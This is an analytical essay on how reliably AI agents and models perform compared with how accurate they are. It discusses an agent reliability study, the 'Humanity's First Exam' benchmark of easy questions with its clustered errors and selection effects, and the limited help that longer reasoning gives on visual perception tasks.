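Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and only one agent setup for each. The setup includes the instructions, the tools and the loop that feeds results back to the model. A setup that checks answers before submitting them might make the same model more consistent. They plan to test widely used setups such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their results also only cover models up to May 2026, so they don't include GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

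The headline finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The accuracy gain looks far larger, but reliability started much nearer its maximum. GPT-5.5 closed 65% of the gap between Haiku's accuracy and a perfect score, and 48% of the same gap in reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less than in the raw gains.

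### Whether capable models need separate reliability tests

One objection to studying reliability is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable. They compare this with fairness, since a classifier that never makes mistakes can't make more of them for one group of people than for another.

But they think the argument doesn't apply in practice, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Imperfect agents with equal accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail, as the four imaginary systems did.

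The objection depends mainly on whether the work people give to models gets harder as fast as the models improve. It has some merit for a fixed job. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.2 and did better on all four other measures in the table. If agents reach nearly 100% accuracy on such tasks, separate reliability tests will add little, at least for the requests and wordings that the accuracy test covers.

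Results on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, support the reply. Claude 3 Haiku failed most of the tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 solved far more but got mixed results on a larger share. As a model improves from failing nearly every task to solving nearly every task, its results will vary along the way unless it goes straight from always failing each task to always solving it. Higher capability can therefore make an agent less predictable before making it more predictable. GAIA alone can't show whether the inconsistency fades as accuracy approaches 100%.

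### Easy questions in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark that tests models much nearer that limit. It has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve simple arithmetic, everyday physics or following an instruction exactly.

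Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. Their scores on this measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Requiring a model to be right on all 16 attempts, four at each of four prompts, lowers its score even if its errors are independent, so the drop should be compared with what independent errors would produce. With independent errors, a model that is right 98% of the time would get all 16 right in 72% of families (0.98¹⁶), and one that is right 96% of the time would do so in 52%. The top five did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in particular families.

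A model with 97% accuracy shows how strongly errors cluster. It would make about 65 errors in 2,176 attempts across all 136 families. Independent errors would affect about 52 families, but at the average score of 85.8%, the errors affect only about 19, with an average of between three and four in each. A family would show this pattern if the model failed one prompt on nearly every try, or two prompts half the time.

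Clustered errors leave most question families unaffected, but they are harder to remove by asking again. If a model gives the same wrong count of mugs every time, a majority vote over several tries will also be wrong. A user who has seen the model answer one variant correctly may also trust it too readily on the next.

A measure that credits occasional success can hide how unreliable weaker models are. Across the 18 models, family pass@4, which gives such credit, exceeded family pass^4 by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Among 12 models the researchers chose as representative, the lowest family pass@4 was 98.5%, while the lowest family pass^4 was 18.6%.

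### What the exam can show about progress

The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. Each family started from a seed prompt that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had failed at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would be surprising. An ordinary sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores.

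This selection would also complicate any claim of progress on the exam. The researchers chose the seeds in May and June 2026 because models had failed them, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. Suppose each of the five models gets a prompt right 95% of the time, independently on each try. The chance of at least one error in their 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the prompt would probably qualify. If a tester ran it again, the same models would usually get it right and would seem to have improved. To measure progress fairly, testers would run the old models again on the finished exam and compare their results with those of the new models.

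The exam doesn't isolate brittleness either. Variants in a family are closely related but aren't necessarily paraphrases. They may show different objects or have different answers, so a model that counts four mugs correctly and then miscounts six has failed a different question. Brittlebench, in contrast, is designed to keep the question and its answer the same.

Even so, the exam suggests that models have become more reliable on easy questions since 2024. The leading models now answer almost all of these questions correctly, although the researchers chose them to expose models' failures. The concern that models aren't completely reliable on easy questions remains, but in a milder form. Kelly and colleagues note that models can fail at elementary tasks while contributing to advanced mathematics, so success on a hard problem still doesn't guarantee success on an easy one.

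### Where extra reasoning helps

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Letting models reason for longer before answering helped far less with visual prompts than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that written reasoning relies on what the model has already seen. More steps can correct an arithmetic mistake, but they may not help the model find an object it overlooked.

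A harder test of images and video gave a similar result. According to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report, Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian gave 25 models 522 tasks that people solve intuitively, such as judging whether a car will fit through a gap. People scored 93.1%, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The developers attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to perception and 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning, averaging 4,000 tokens per answer, didn't solve the problem and sometimes lowered accuracy. That finding is more informative than the 94% figure, because a test made entirely of images and video will naturally produce many visual errors.

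The benefit of reasoning is also uneven for agents. In the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability rose less than their accuracy. They weren't significantly better at predicting their own success on GAIA, or significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The reasoning models also tended to be newer and more capable in other ways, so the improvements can't be attributed to reasoning alone.
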